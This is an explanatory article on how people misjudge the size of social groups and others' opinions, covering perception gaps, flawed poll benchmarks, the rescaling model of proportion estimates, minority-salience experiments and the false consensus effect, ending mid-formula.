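# How people misjudge the size of groups and the opinions of others, and how generative AI could make it worse

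## What people misjudge about each other, and how it is measured

Misperceptions about others are mistaken beliefs about who other people are, what they do or what they think. People misjudge the size of social groups, such as the percentage of immigrants in the population, and the number of their fellow citizens who hold a view, such as support for a carbon tax. Whole populations can err in the same direction. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study in 11 countries, people in every country underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Generative AI, software that writes fluent text on request, is another possible source of error, because readers and pollsters can mistake its posts and survey answers for those of real people.

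The *actual share* is the percentage of a population that belongs to a group or holds a view, according to the best available measurement. The *perceived share* is the percentage that people guess. The *perception gap* is the perceived share minus the actual share, in percentage points. If 10 percent of a town's residents are left-handed and residents guess 25 percent on average, the gap is +15 points. If 70 percent of residents want a new bus lane and the average guess is 45 percent, the gap is −25 points. The guess about the bus lane is also a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe. The guess about left-handers is not, because it concerns a trait rather than an opinion.

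### How a study works

Researchers measure how far people misjudge others' opinions by comparing their guesses with a benchmark. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 American adults through the survey company Ipsos in the spring of 2021. Respondents read a short description of a policy and typed in the percentage of Americans they thought supported it. The researchers took the actual percentages from national polls that a Yale University program had run through Ipsos the same year. They copied Yale's wording for the policies so that favorable wording would raise both numbers alike. Actual support for a carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes was 67 percent, while the mean guess was 36.6 percent. For wind and solar power on public land, the figures were 80 and 43.4 percent.

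The mean guess can be wrong because most people are wrong or because a few are very wrong. In this study, most respondents were wrong in the same direction, with between 79 and 88 percent guessing too low on each item. Guesses clustered around 50 percent and 25 percent, round figures that people seem to fall back on. But in the earlier example of a town where 10 percent of residents are left-handed, five residents might guess 5, 8, 10, 12 and 65 percent. Their mean guess would be 20 percent, double the actual share, even though the median would be exactly right and only one resident would be more than five points off. A journalist could truthfully report either that residents' average guess was double the actual share or that the typical resident knew how many people were left-handed.

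Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. Carlson and Hill (2021), in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, gave 3,253 American adults a few facts about real voters from a 2016 election survey, such as their race, state or party, and asked how likely each was to have voted for Donald Trump rather than Hillary Clinton. Two-thirds of the subjects could earn ten cents per answer for accuracy. On average, subjects overestimated Trump's support by 2.3 points (median 0.9), while earlier work on second-order beliefs had reported errors of around 20. But Trump voters erred by 8.6 points toward Trump, and Clinton voters by 3.5 toward Clinton. Subjects also put the chance of a Trump vote at about 70 percent when nearly all voters with a given combination of traits had chosen him, and at about 30 percent when almost none had. Some of this error may be noise, since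 many of the 14,312 combinations must rest on very few surveyed voters. Trump's support was 48 percent, so a subject who answered 50 every time would have had about as small an average error. Subjects' guesses did rise and fall with the true figures, which is better evidence that people know something about other voters.

The answer scale can also affect how large a misperception appears. In *Regional variation in social norm nudges*, 7,191 respondents rated their own support for a less ambitious set of EU climate goals on a five-point scale, and then estimated the support of others. The averages were close, at 3.83 for themselves and 3.68 for others, and 70 percent chose one of the two supportive answers in each case. But 28 percent fully supported the goals, while only 9 percent thought that others fully did. Some of this gap may come from the format, because someone who knows that a quarter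 of the public is enthusiastic could still pick plain "support" as the best description of people in general.

It is also unclear how often the number a respondent types reflects a belief at all. *Measuring misperceptions*, which deals with beliefs about facts rather than about other people, found that almost all survey respondents who denied that global temperatures have risen were guessing blindly, and their answers were highly unstable. Some estimates of a group's size are probably blind guesses too.

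### When the benchmark is wrong

A census or register can often supply a group's actual share of the population, but the benchmark for an opinion is what people told a pollster about themselves, which they may have overstated. Tiede, Maur and Betsch examined this in five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States, first circulated as *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that in one experiment, 37 percent of participants said they were willing to give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 percent did when they got the chance. Participants guessed that 34 percent of the others had said yes, which was 3 points too low, and that 23 percent had donated, which was 19 points too high. Most research on climate attitudes has relied on what people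 say rather than what they do. Tiede told Milligan that the 37 and 4 percent figures are only loosely comparable, since people with more time and a free choice of charity might have given more, so 4 percent is probably too low a benchmark. Still, when a study finds that people underestimate others' willingness to pay, this may partly be because respondents do not take such promises at face value.

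Wording shifts the benchmark by smaller amounts. Sparkman and colleagues asked people to guess what percentage of Americans worry about "climate change", and the mean guess was 43.3 percent. The Yale poll had asked about "global warming" and found 66 percent at least somewhat worried, 23 points above the mean guess. Another national poll from early 2021 found 72 percent at least somewhat concerned about "global climate change", 29 points above it. Loosely defined categories cause a similar problem for estimates of group size. If a respondent counts the locally born children of immigrants as immigrants and the census does not, the guess and the benchmark refer to different groups.

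Whether a guess counts as wrong also depends on the sample in the survey used to check it. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, announced a "quiet revival" of churchgoing based on two online polls by the company YouGov. The polls showed monthly attendance in England and Wales rising from 8 percent in 2018 to 12 percent in 2024, as Lamb reported for CNN. For a year, anyone who guessed that churchgoing was flat would have counted as misinformed. Then, before Easter 2026, YouGov said that apparently fraudulent respondents had spoiled the data, and the charity withdrew the report, according to NatCen's *No revival in sight*. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the report with the British Social Attitudes survey, which had shown no rise among young adults, with 8 percent of those aged 18 to 34 being Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6 percent in 2024.

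Samples of volunteers who answer online for small rewards ("opt-in" samples) are prone to bogus answers, and Pew Research Center has found that these distort estimates of rare attitudes and behaviours the most. Suppose 6 percent of a sample answer a yes-or-no question at random. If half of the sincere respondents would say yes, the poll still shows 50 percent. If only 2 percent would, the poll shows nearly 5 percent, more than double the true share. Using such a poll as the benchmark makes people who overestimate small minorities seem more accurate than they are. Screening does not always help. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes a test in which checking respondents against voter files increased the error because it removed genuine people.

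### What 434 perceptions have in common

Any one study is open to such doubts, so it helps to look across many. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, gathered 81 papers, mostly from economics, that measured, outside the laboratory, what people believe about others. (The 2021 working paper covered 79, and that figure still circulates.) The papers contain 434 elicited perceptions and 1,067,715 observations, on subjects from tax evasion in Uruguay to hand-washing among American students. Fifty-three of the papers had the data needed for the main analysis.

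Some papers asked for percentages and others for incomes or positions on a scale, so Bursztyn and Yang needed a common test of accuracy. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the truth. More than half of the respondents came that close in only a fifth of the perceptions, and more than three-quarters missed in over 30 percent. The test is easier to pass where the truth varies widely, and nearly everyone passes it on some questions about income. Bursztyn and Yang did not select papers for finding errors, but they think such findings are probably overrepresented in the published literature, which would make people look less accurate than they are. They also treat what people report about themselves as the truth, though they concede that people may answer more honestly about others when a subject carries stigma. Some studies that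 checked found this to be a minor problem, but one on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic found that it mattered.

There is some evidence that the errors are not just noise. Paying people for accuracy made no systematic difference, and neither did asking for percentages rather than absolute numbers. Inattentive or uncertain respondents might drift toward the middle of the scale, which would make them most accurate when the true answer is near the middle. Bursztyn and Yang saw no such pattern, but a cutoff for accuracy applied to such varied questions could easily miss one.

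The guesses also fall mostly on one side of the truth, whereas noise would scatter them evenly on both sides. The economists divided the number of people who err in the more common direction by the number who err in the other. This ratio is above 1.5 in about 80 percent of the papers, above 2.5 in almost half, and close to 1 in only about a tenth. In European countries, three people overestimate the share of immigrants for each one who underestimates it; in the United States, more than eleven do. The imbalance has little to do with whether the true figure is high or low. Stereotypes, a habit of assuming that others resemble oneself, fear of speaking openly and slanted media could each produce it, but it is not clear from the data which does.

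People judge their own group better than other groups. On more than half of the questions that allow a comparison, more respondents were right about their own group, and guesses about outsiders were more scattered and more one-sided. For example, Democrats were 42 percent more likely than Republicans to estimate correctly how many Democrats are atheists or agnostics. The evidence for this pattern comes from eight papers, mostly about American politics, so it may not hold elsewhere.

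People's own attitudes and behaviour were also mostly positively correlated with what they believed about others in the 17 papers that recorded both. Among university students in Switzerland, the correlation between donating to a charitable fund and the share of fellow students they thought had donated was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation is negative for out-groups, whom people tend to see as their own opposites. These correlations don't show whether people project their views onto others or adopt the views they think others hold.

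Many of the papers also tried to correct the error. In an *information treatment*, researchers tell a randomly chosen group the actual share and compare them with people who were not told. The review also includes some treatments that used stories or training programmes. Across all the treatments, beliefs moved in the intended direction in every paper but one, where parents of Zambian girls rated their daughters lower against classmates after the girls took a negotiation course. In about 40 percent of the studies, people moved at least halfway to the truth, and in none did they overshoot it. Stories and training produced three of the five largest shifts, but only six studies used them.

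Behaviour moved less. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang used a *persuasion rate*:

persuasion rate = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups who take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the information, and y_0 is the share who would have acted anyway. Suppose everyone in the treated group and no one in the control group received the information, and 28 percent of the treated group signed a petition, compared with 20 percent of the control group. The rate is then 100 × 0.08 / 0.8, or 10 percent, which means the information persuaded one in ten of those who would not otherwise have signed. The rates in the review run from 0 to 50 percent, and about a third exceed 10 percent.

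Nearly all of those high rates come from studies that measured the outcome straight after the treatment. One experiment on immigration that did so had a rate of 23 percent, while another that asked Italian voters about politicians more than a week later had a rate of 0.4 percent. It is unclear whether the effect fades with time, because the studies with a delay were also more often about politics, where people may be harder to move whenever they are asked, and very few papers followed the same people over both the short and the long run. The corrected belief may fade, or it may last but change nothing else, as when someone learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes than they had supposed and falls back on the idea that immigrants take jobs.

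### Why these beliefs matter

People use their beliefs about others to decide what to do. Carlson and Hill cite research in which voters rely on these beliefs when deciding whether to vote and whom to support, and in which people use them to prepare for disagreement before a conversation. Sparkman and colleagues cite evidence that people who underestimate their peers' concern about climate change are less willing to bring it up. The researchers also expect that overestimating the opposition's numbers adds to the pressure to conform, though their survey did not test this. Altiorem's *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* summarises a survey of 125 countries in which people's own willingness to give up income for the climate was 0.46 points higher for each extra percentage point of willingness they perceived in others. This is a correlation,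 and some of it may arise because willing people assume that everyone else is willing too.

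## Why small shares are guessed too high and large shares too low

In January 2022 YouGov asked Americans to guess what percentage of the country's adults belonged to each of 43 groups, splitting the questions between two samples of 1,000 citizens. Respondents overestimated small groups, with average guesses of 27 percent for Muslims (actually about 1), 41 percent for Black Americans (actually 12), 30 percent for Jewish Americans (actually 2), and 21 percent for transgender people (actually 0.6). They underestimated majorities, putting Christians at 58 percent (actually 70) and people with at least a high school degree at 65 percent (actually 89). Their guesses were most accurate for groups that make up about half the population, such as married people, whom they put at 55 percent (actually 51).

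Prejudice and television, which many journalists and academics have blamed for guesses like these, don't easily explain why YouGov's respondents also misjudged the size of groups that hardly anyone fears and that rarely make the news. They thought that 34 percent of Americans were left-handed, when the real figure is 10 to 12 percent. They also thought that 30 percent of Americans lived in New York City, when 3 percent do, as Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* recounts. Guesses about pet owners and people who had read a book in the past year were wrong in similar ways.

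The guesses for Christians, Jews and Muslims add up to 115 percent, which was possible because YouGov asked about each group separately and did not make the answers sum to 100. Few respondents are likely to have pictured such a country. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, does not criticize YouGov's sampling but warns against reading the figures as literal beliefs. Respondents did know something about the groups' relative sizes, since ranking the groups by guessed size gives roughly the right order, as YouGov pointed out in a later study.

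A few careless answers that pull up the mean may explain some of the overestimation. YouGov's median guesses tended to be closer to the truth, but they missed in the same direction, so a careless minority cannot be the whole explanation.

### A formula for uncertain guesses

*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) proposed that the errors come from how people estimate any proportion they are unsure of. Psychologists had already seen for decades that people overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones in tasks with no social content, such as judging what share of the letters in a list are A's or what share of the dots on a screen are white.

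Landy and colleagues argue that this can be a sensible way to guess. Suppose a walker comes across three trees of an unfamiliar species, all exceptionally tall. The species may be very tall, or these three may be unusual, so a reasonable estimate of its average height lies between the height of those three and that of trees in general. Similarly, an American who has met very few Cambodian Americans, who make up about 0.07 percent of the population, might suspect that the group's share is below 1 percent. But that person would also know that personal experience is a poor sample and that most groups are bigger, and so would raise the guess, just as they would lower it for a very large group. This shift of uncertain guesses from the value a person has in mind toward a typical value is called *rescaling*. Statisticians do something similar when they "shrink" extreme estimates toward a common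 value, which biases individual estimates but reduces the overall error.

One argument for a typical value of 50 percent is that every group has a complement (Asian Americans and everyone else, for example). The two shares add up to 100 percent, so the average over all possible groups is exactly 50. Landy and colleagues concede that people may in practice think more often about minorities, which would make the typical value lower.

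To turn this into a formula, they first convert a proportion into odds, the share that belongs to a group divided by the share that does not. If a train runs late 20 percent of the time, the odds of it being late are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. They then take the natural logarithm of the odds, because people seem to judge many quantities by ratios rather than by differences. These *log odds* are 0 for 50 percent, about −1.4 for 20 percent and about −2.8 for 6 percent. On this scale, the step from 20 percent down to 6 is about as large as the step from 50 down to 20.

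The second step is a weighted average of the person's own impression and a *prior*, meaning what the person would expect of a typical group before considering this one:

L = γ × ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − γ) × ln δ

Here p is the person's impression of the group's share, as a proportion. The weight γ (gamma) runs from 0, where the person ignores the impression and gives the same answer for every group, to 1, where the person reports the impression unchanged. The prior δ (delta) is in odds, so a prior of 50 percent means δ = 1, and the second term is zero because ln 1 = 0.

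The last step turns the averaged log odds back into a proportion:

guess = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Put together, the three steps give

guess = δ^(1−γ) × p^γ / (δ^(1−γ) × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With a gamma of 0.3 and a prior of 50 percent, someone whose impression is exactly right would guess 20 percent for a group of 1 percent. The group's odds are 1/99, and its log odds are −4.6. Multiplying the log odds by 0.3 gives −1.38, which corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 20 percent. The same steps turn 12 percent into 35 percent and 90 percent into 66 percent. The table shows the results for some of YouGov's groups.

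| Group | Actual share (%) | Formula with γ = 0.3 and a 50% prior (%) | Mean guess, YouGov (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 0.6 | 18 | 21 |
| Muslims | 1 | 20 | 27 |
| Jewish Americans | 2 | 24 | 30 |
| Asian Americans | 6 | 30 | 29 |
| Left-handed people | about 11 | 35 | 34 |
| Black Americans | 12 | 35 | 41 |
| Christians | 70 | 56 | 58 |
| High school degree or more | 89 | 65 | 65 |

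The gamma and the prior in this table are illustrative, not fitted to data, so the similarity between the last two columns doesn't test the model. The differences between them don't mean much either. For example, the guess for Muslims is 7 points above the formula's result here, but slightly below the 29 percent that the formula gives with a gamma of 0.2.

Expressing these errors as multiples can mislead. With the same gamma and prior, the formula adds between 19 and 25 points to any share from 1 to 12 percent, so a 1 percent group seems twenty times its real size and a 12 percent group only three times. Americans overestimate the share of Muslims by a factor of 27 and the share of Black Americans by a factor of about 3.5, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are more confused about Muslims.

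### How well the formula fits

Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two surveys that others had used as evidence of bias about particular topics. In the first, from 2014, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 11,527 people in 14 countries what percentage of their compatriots were Muslims, Christians, immigrants, unemployed or over 65, and also asked about voting and teenage pregnancy. Of the 98 average guesses, 95 erred as expected, too high for small shares and too low for large ones. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 17 percentage points when measured against the actual shares, and 6 when measured against what the formula predicts for people whose impressions are accurate. In the second, the European Social Survey, 38,339 people in 20 countries guessed the percentage of their country's population that was born abroad. The typical error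 was 9 points against the actual shares and 5 against the formula's predictions.

The error left over after applying the formula had the opposite sign from the original error for 43 of the 98 Ipsos items and for 9 of the 20 countries in the European survey. All 14 countries in the Ipsos poll overestimated immigration, some by as much as eightfold, yet most of their guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. Landy and colleagues conclude that the puzzle is why people do not overestimate immigration even more.

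The reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the gamma and delta that best fitted these same guesses. A curve fitted this way leaves roughly half of the guesses on each side. The European survey asked only about immigrants, so its guesses would split this way even if fear had inflated every answer, because the inflation would also have shifted the curve. The Ipsos result is more informative because one curve had to fit seven different subjects, and guesses about immigrants were low compared with guesses about other groups of similar size.

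Landy and colleagues also had only country averages for the Ipsos poll, and even if each person follows the formula, the average of their guesses does not follow it exactly. For *The psychophysics of society*, Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) therefore studied individuals, asking 400 Americans recruited through an online labour market about 24 groups. These included some unlikely to stir anyone's feelings, such as people under 95 and people who live east of the Mississippi. On average, participants guessed too high for all 14 groups below half the population, by a mean of 7.4 points, and too low for all 10 groups above half, by 15.1 points. Allowing for rescaling cut the typical error by at least half. The pattern was the same when they excluded the roughly 10% of participants who had failed an attention check, which is further evidence against careless answering as the main cause.

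One of their items shows how rescaling can change the interpretation of a guess. About 88 percent of American adults have a high school diploma, and the mean guess was 73 percent. The formula predicts a guess of 69 percent from people who know the true figure but hedge as much as these participants did on other questions. If the participants hedged that much here too, their underlying impression was slightly too high, even though their mean guess was about 15 points too low.

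If people rescale because they are uncertain, those who know less should rescale more. Marghetis and colleagues found that participants with less political knowledge and those who were worse with numbers did rescale more, while age, gender, party, ethnic background and education made no significant difference. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that people are hedging, because someone who has no idea how big any of the groups are will also give similar answers for all of them, and similar answers produce a low gamma in the formula.

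The largest test so far, *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025), analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling explained much of the systematic error, and did so far better than bias toward particular groups. People made the same errors about racial groups, nonracial groups and groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

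In their review, Bursztyn and Yang did not find that guesses were more accurate near the middle of the scale. But their review covered a mixture of questions, and rescaling is much easier to see in guesses about population percentages that range from near 0 to near 100. Rescaling may also partly explain why participants in one experiment by Tiede, Maur and Betsch overestimated how many of the others had donated to charity.

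What rescaling implies about people's beliefs is less clear. One explanation is that people have a fairly accurate sense of how common a group is but distort it when they have to give a percentage, so the guess is partly an artefact of the question. Another is that people doubt their own impression and settle on a compromise. The guess is then their best estimate, and they do believe something false, though for innocent reasons. Landy and colleagues draw on both ideas and leave open whether people vote based on the rescaled number or the impression behind it. If they vote based on the impression, a perception gap of 26 points for Muslims could go with political behaviour that reflects a much smaller error. Studies that collect only percentages can't settle this.

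### Fear, media and contact

Older explanations depend on which group is being judged. One is that people overestimate the groups they fear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes research by Ponce de Leon, Rifkin and Larrick in which people overestimated the presence of groups that seemed to threaten their values, and could see such a group as dominating a place where it was in the minority. Earlier work found that people who feel more threatened by minorities also guess that minorities are larger. Landy and colleagues accept this finding but point out that these people may be less certain of the figures, which would raise their guesses even if fear had no effect.

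YouGov tested whether fear inflates guesses about the size of minorities. If it does, members of a minority should estimate its size better than others do, since they presumably do not fear themselves. They were no better, and often worse. Black respondents guessed on average that 52 percent of American adults were Black, while other respondents guessed 39 percent. First-generation immigrants put their own share at 40 percent and non-immigrants put it at 31, when the actual share was 14. This is good evidence that fear is not the main cause. The test cannot rule out that fear adds something to outsiders' guesses, because members of a group tend to know more people like themselves, which gives them a separate reason to guess high.

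A survey of Americans by Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) also suggests that contact matters. They asked about the presence of people of colour in the respondent's neighbourhood, city, state and country. The probability of overestimating rose from the local to the national level, and people of colour overestimated their own group more often. Rescaling can explain the first result, because people can see who lives on their street but have to guess about the country. It can explain the second only if members of a group start with a higher impression of its size, which contact could give them, or are less sure of the numbers.

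The media explanation has similar limits. Bloomberg once attributed overestimates of the LGBT population to television shows such as *Glee* and *Modern Family*, and heavy coverage may well make a group seem larger. But coverage can hardly explain why Americans misjudge how many Americans own washing machines. If fear or coverage explained the errors, they should also differ between countries, because the groups that people fear or see on television differ. Yet one curve fits most of the guesses in all 14 countries of the Ipsos poll. Landy and colleagues accept that fear and media coverage may cause some of the error that remains after rescaling, but they object to treating the whole gap between a guess and the truth as a measure of either.

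### Attention to rare faces

The error may also begin earlier, when people look around them. In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) argue that people notice and remember what is uncommon, so members of a minority stand out and seem more numerous than they are. In 12 experiments with 942 participants in Israel and the United States, nearly 83 percent overestimated the size of the minority.

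According to Scientific American, some of the experiments took place at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where 9.28 percent of students were Palestinian Israelis. Jewish students estimated the share at 31.56 percent and Palestinian students at 35.81 percent. In the American experiments, participants saw 20 grids of 100 photographs for two seconds each and estimated the percentages of Black and White faces. When 25 percent of the faces were Black, both White and Black participants guessed about 43 percent.

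Either attention or rescaling could explain these guesses. With the illustrative gamma of 0.3 and a prior of 50 percent, the rescaling formula turns 9.28 percent into 34 percent and 25 percent into 42 percent, close to what the participants said. But when 45 percent of the faces in a display were Black, White participants guessed 58.85 percent and Black participants 56.18 percent, so both groups took the minority for a majority. Rescaling alone cannot produce these guesses if the impression is accurate and the prior is no higher than 50 percent, because a rescaled guess always lies between the impression and the prior.

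Kardosh and Sklar (2026) used this result to argue against Guay and colleagues in a February letter, *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*. The arithmetic supports their argument. The formula produces both of the White participants' guesses (43 percent for a true 25 and 59 percent for a true 45) only with a gamma of about 0.7 and a prior of about 84 percent. Participants would have had to expect more than four in five of the faces to be Black, which is not plausible.

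The result shows that accurate impressions plus rescaling are not enough to explain what happened in these displays, but it does not refute rescaling. Landy and colleagues had already noted that their model can start from a biased impression, so attention could inflate the impression and rescaling could then act on it. Kardosh and Sklar think both processes probably contribute. Guay and colleagues appear not to have published a reply.

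The letter's other argument is based on an experiment in which 100 White participants saw grids with 25 percent Black faces and grids with 25 percent White faces. They overestimated the rarer faces in both cases, but by more when those faces were Black. Any difference caused by rescaling should be in the opposite direction, because people who are used to Black Americans being a minority should have a lower prior for them. Kardosh and her colleagues concluded that people's knowledge of who is a minority in society adds to the overestimation.

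Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that dark faces are easier to see against the grids' white background. They repeated the experiment with 199 participants, using both white and black backgrounds, and found that the asymmetry depended on the background colour. They then found the same pattern in another 195 participants when they replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs, about which people have no social knowledge. They did not dispute that people overestimate whatever is rarer in a display, which earlier researchers had shown with objects such as coloured marbles. But if the grids with 45 percent Black faces had the same white background, contrast could also have helped push those guesses past 50 percent.

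Kardosh and her colleagues responded with a replication that again found the asymmetry, and the two camps later agreed to test the question together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues report the results in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). Large language models organised the competing claims and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined into two. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces on the screen and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority in the display, and did so more when it was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. Social experience therefore seems to matter, even though the original experiment was a poor way to show it.

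It is unclear how much these experiments explain guesses about a whole country. Participants report on faces they have just seen in 20 grids, while respondents in a national survey have to draw on years of scattered experience and news. Attention to the unusual could well explain errors about a campus or a workplace. It explains little about errors in guessing how many people have passports, washing machines or high school diplomas, because nobody can see who has these by looking at a crowd.

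The evidence that inflated impressions affect people's politics is also thin. In the last of the 2022 experiments, some participants viewed grids with 5 percent Black faces, representing students in a college programme, and guessed that 14.75 percent were Black. Others watched a video that gave the figure of 5 percent. Both groups rated how much more the college should do to increase diversity, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first group averaged 71.07 and the second 74.5. Kardosh and Sklar take this to show that overestimation weakens support for diversity, but the difference is small and the two groups had received their information in quite different forms.

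### Where hedging toward the middle is not enough

Neither rescaling toward 50 percent nor attention to rare faces can explain the largest errors about climate policy. In the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, 67 percent of Americans supported a carbon tax, but the mean guess was 36.6 percent. With a gamma of 0.3 and a prior of 50 percent, people with an accurate impression would have guessed 55 percent, and even stronger rescaling would not have taken their guesses below 50. Getting 36.6 percent from the formula requires a prior of about 25 percent, which would mean that people expect only a quarter of the public to support a typical climate policy. That expectation would itself be a mistaken belief about other people, perhaps picked up from the people they know.

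## Judging the public from oneself and one's acquaintances

People who have no figures can still use themselves and the people they know best as a guide. *False consensus* is the tendency of people who hold a view or make a choice to think it is more common than other people think it is. Ross, Greene and House demonstrated this in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and note how passers-by reacted. Half of the boards read "Eat at Joe's" and half "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. Each student ticked yes or no in private, then estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

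Forty-eight of the 80 students, or 60 percent, agreed to the request. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62.2 percent of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 33.0 percent. The gap was about as large among 104 other students who only read about the request and imagined their answer.

False consensus is a difference between two groups' guesses, so it doesn't require anyone to overestimate their own side. Seventy percent of students agreed to wear a sign reading "Eat at Joe's", but those who agreed guessed that only 60.8 percent would. This still counts as false consensus, because those who refused guessed 43.3 percent. Students split evenly over wearing a "Repent" sign, and each side thought it was a clear majority. Those who agreed guessed that 63.5 percent would, and those who refused guessed 23.3 percent.

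The effect is not limited to odd requests. Another 80 students described themselves on 34 items and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 of the items, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than the other students did. For example, students who preferred brown bread thought that 52.5 percent of students shared that preference, while those who preferred white bread thought that 37.4 percent preferred brown. But the differences were negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis and watching television. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

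Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mix with others like themselves, and their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. They also fill in the missing details of a situation, so a student who expects ridicule for wearing the sign will probably refuse and assume that others expect ridicule too. Survey questions leave similar gaps, because people attach different meanings even to common words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans to compare animals or politicians (is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?) and to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. Two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree, but participants expected more agreement than there was.

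### Is one's own choice evidence?

The word "false" implies a mistake, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that there need not be one. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sign and treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This is a *uniform prior*, and its average is 50 percent. The student then notices that they would wear it themselves. They are a member of the population in question, so this is a sample of one, and it is more likely to come up if the share is high. A share of 80 percent is now four times as plausible as a share of 20 percent. If p is the share, as a proportion, the new average is

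expected share = ∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A student who would refuse reaches 1/3 by the same reasoning. The two students have done nothing wrong, and they are 33 points apart. Dawes (1999) complained that psychologists call this inference a false consensus effect only when the single observation happens to be about oneself.

The Stanford students' guesses of 62.2 and 33.0 percent are close to 67 and 33, but they support Dawes less than they seem to, because few students can have thought that 2 percent and 98 percent were as likely as 50. Anyone who already knows something about their fellow students should let their own choice shift their estimate less. The gap for "Repent" alone was 40 points, which is more than a uniform prior allows. The gap was also 40 points in an example from the blog Data Colada, where shoppers who had bought laundry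 detergent guessed that 69 percent of others had, and those who had not bought any guessed 29 percent.

The economist Christoph Vanberg makes a similar case without a uniform prior. In the model in Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, the world is in one of two equally likely states, and each person privately receives a hint that points to the true state with probability p, then acts on it. Someone who has received a hint should expect another person to have received the same one, and so to act the same way, with probability

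q = p² + (1 − p)²

If hints are right 80 percent of the time, q is 68 percent. Everyone then expects others to behave as they do, even though nobody's behaviour depends on that expectation. This matters for studies that treat a correlation between people's behaviour and their expectations of others as a sign of social influence. In the 125-country climate survey, for example, people's own willingness to give up income was correlated with the willingness they saw in others, but this could happen among rational people who ignored each other.

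*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) accepted that one's own answer is evidence of what others think and tested whether people give it the right weight. If it is just one observation, it should count as much as anyone else's. The study asked 97 students at Brown University whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and what percentage of people would agree. The students also learned how one other student, supposedly picked at random by a computer, had answered. Students who agreed with the statement gave final estimates 21.2 percentage points higher than those who disagreed. The other student's answer made a difference of only 9.5 points. Giving one's own answer some extra weight may be reasonable, since people know that they answered sincerely, but more than double is harder to justify.

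In their next experiment, they told 222 students about the sandwich-board study and asked them to estimate how many participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then had to imagine meeting 1, then 3, then 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. Under a uniform prior, if k out of n people have agreed, the best estimate of the share who agree is (k + 1) / (n + 2). A student's own choice counts as one more observation, so the estimates of students who would have worn the sign and those who would not should differ by 1 / (n + 3). That is 33 percentage points when n is 0 but only about 4 when n is 20. The actual gap started at 19.8 points and was still 14.9 after the students imagined meeting 20 participants who had agreed. At that point, students who would have refused estimated that 52 percent had agreed, while the formula gives 91 percent.

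Another 97 students did the same exercise with an urn of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. After drawing one blue chip, three-quarters still estimated that half of the chips were blue, though the formula gives 67 percent. If students ignore a single chip but rely heavily on a single choice of their own, they are probably not applying Bayes's rule to either. So Dawes may be wrong about how people reach their guesses, even if he is right about what a sensible person could conclude.

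The habit is also hard to break. Krueger and Clement had 122 students answer 40 statements from a personality test and estimate how many people would agree with each. For all 40, students who agreed gave higher estimates than those who disagreed. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate significantly reduced it. Vanberg predicts that the effect should disappear when people face the same situation repeatedly and see what others do. Krueger and Clement did not quite test this, because after seeing the true figure for one statement, students moved on to a different one. Projecting their own answers also helped the students a little. Their estimates had a weak correlation with the true figures (0.07), which fell almost to zero once the researchers removed the influence of those answers.

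False consensus is largest among people in the minority, according to an article by the psychologist Brett Pelham for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one sample, the 30 percent of college students who believed in technologically advanced aliens thought that about 60 percent of their peers did too. This can happen even if people in the minority and the majority estimate in the same way. Someone who always guesses that two-thirds of people agree with them will be 37 points too high if the actual share is 30 percent, and 23 points too low if it is 90 percent.

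If everyone did this, the average guess for a view with an actual share of p would be

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/3 = 1/3 + p/3

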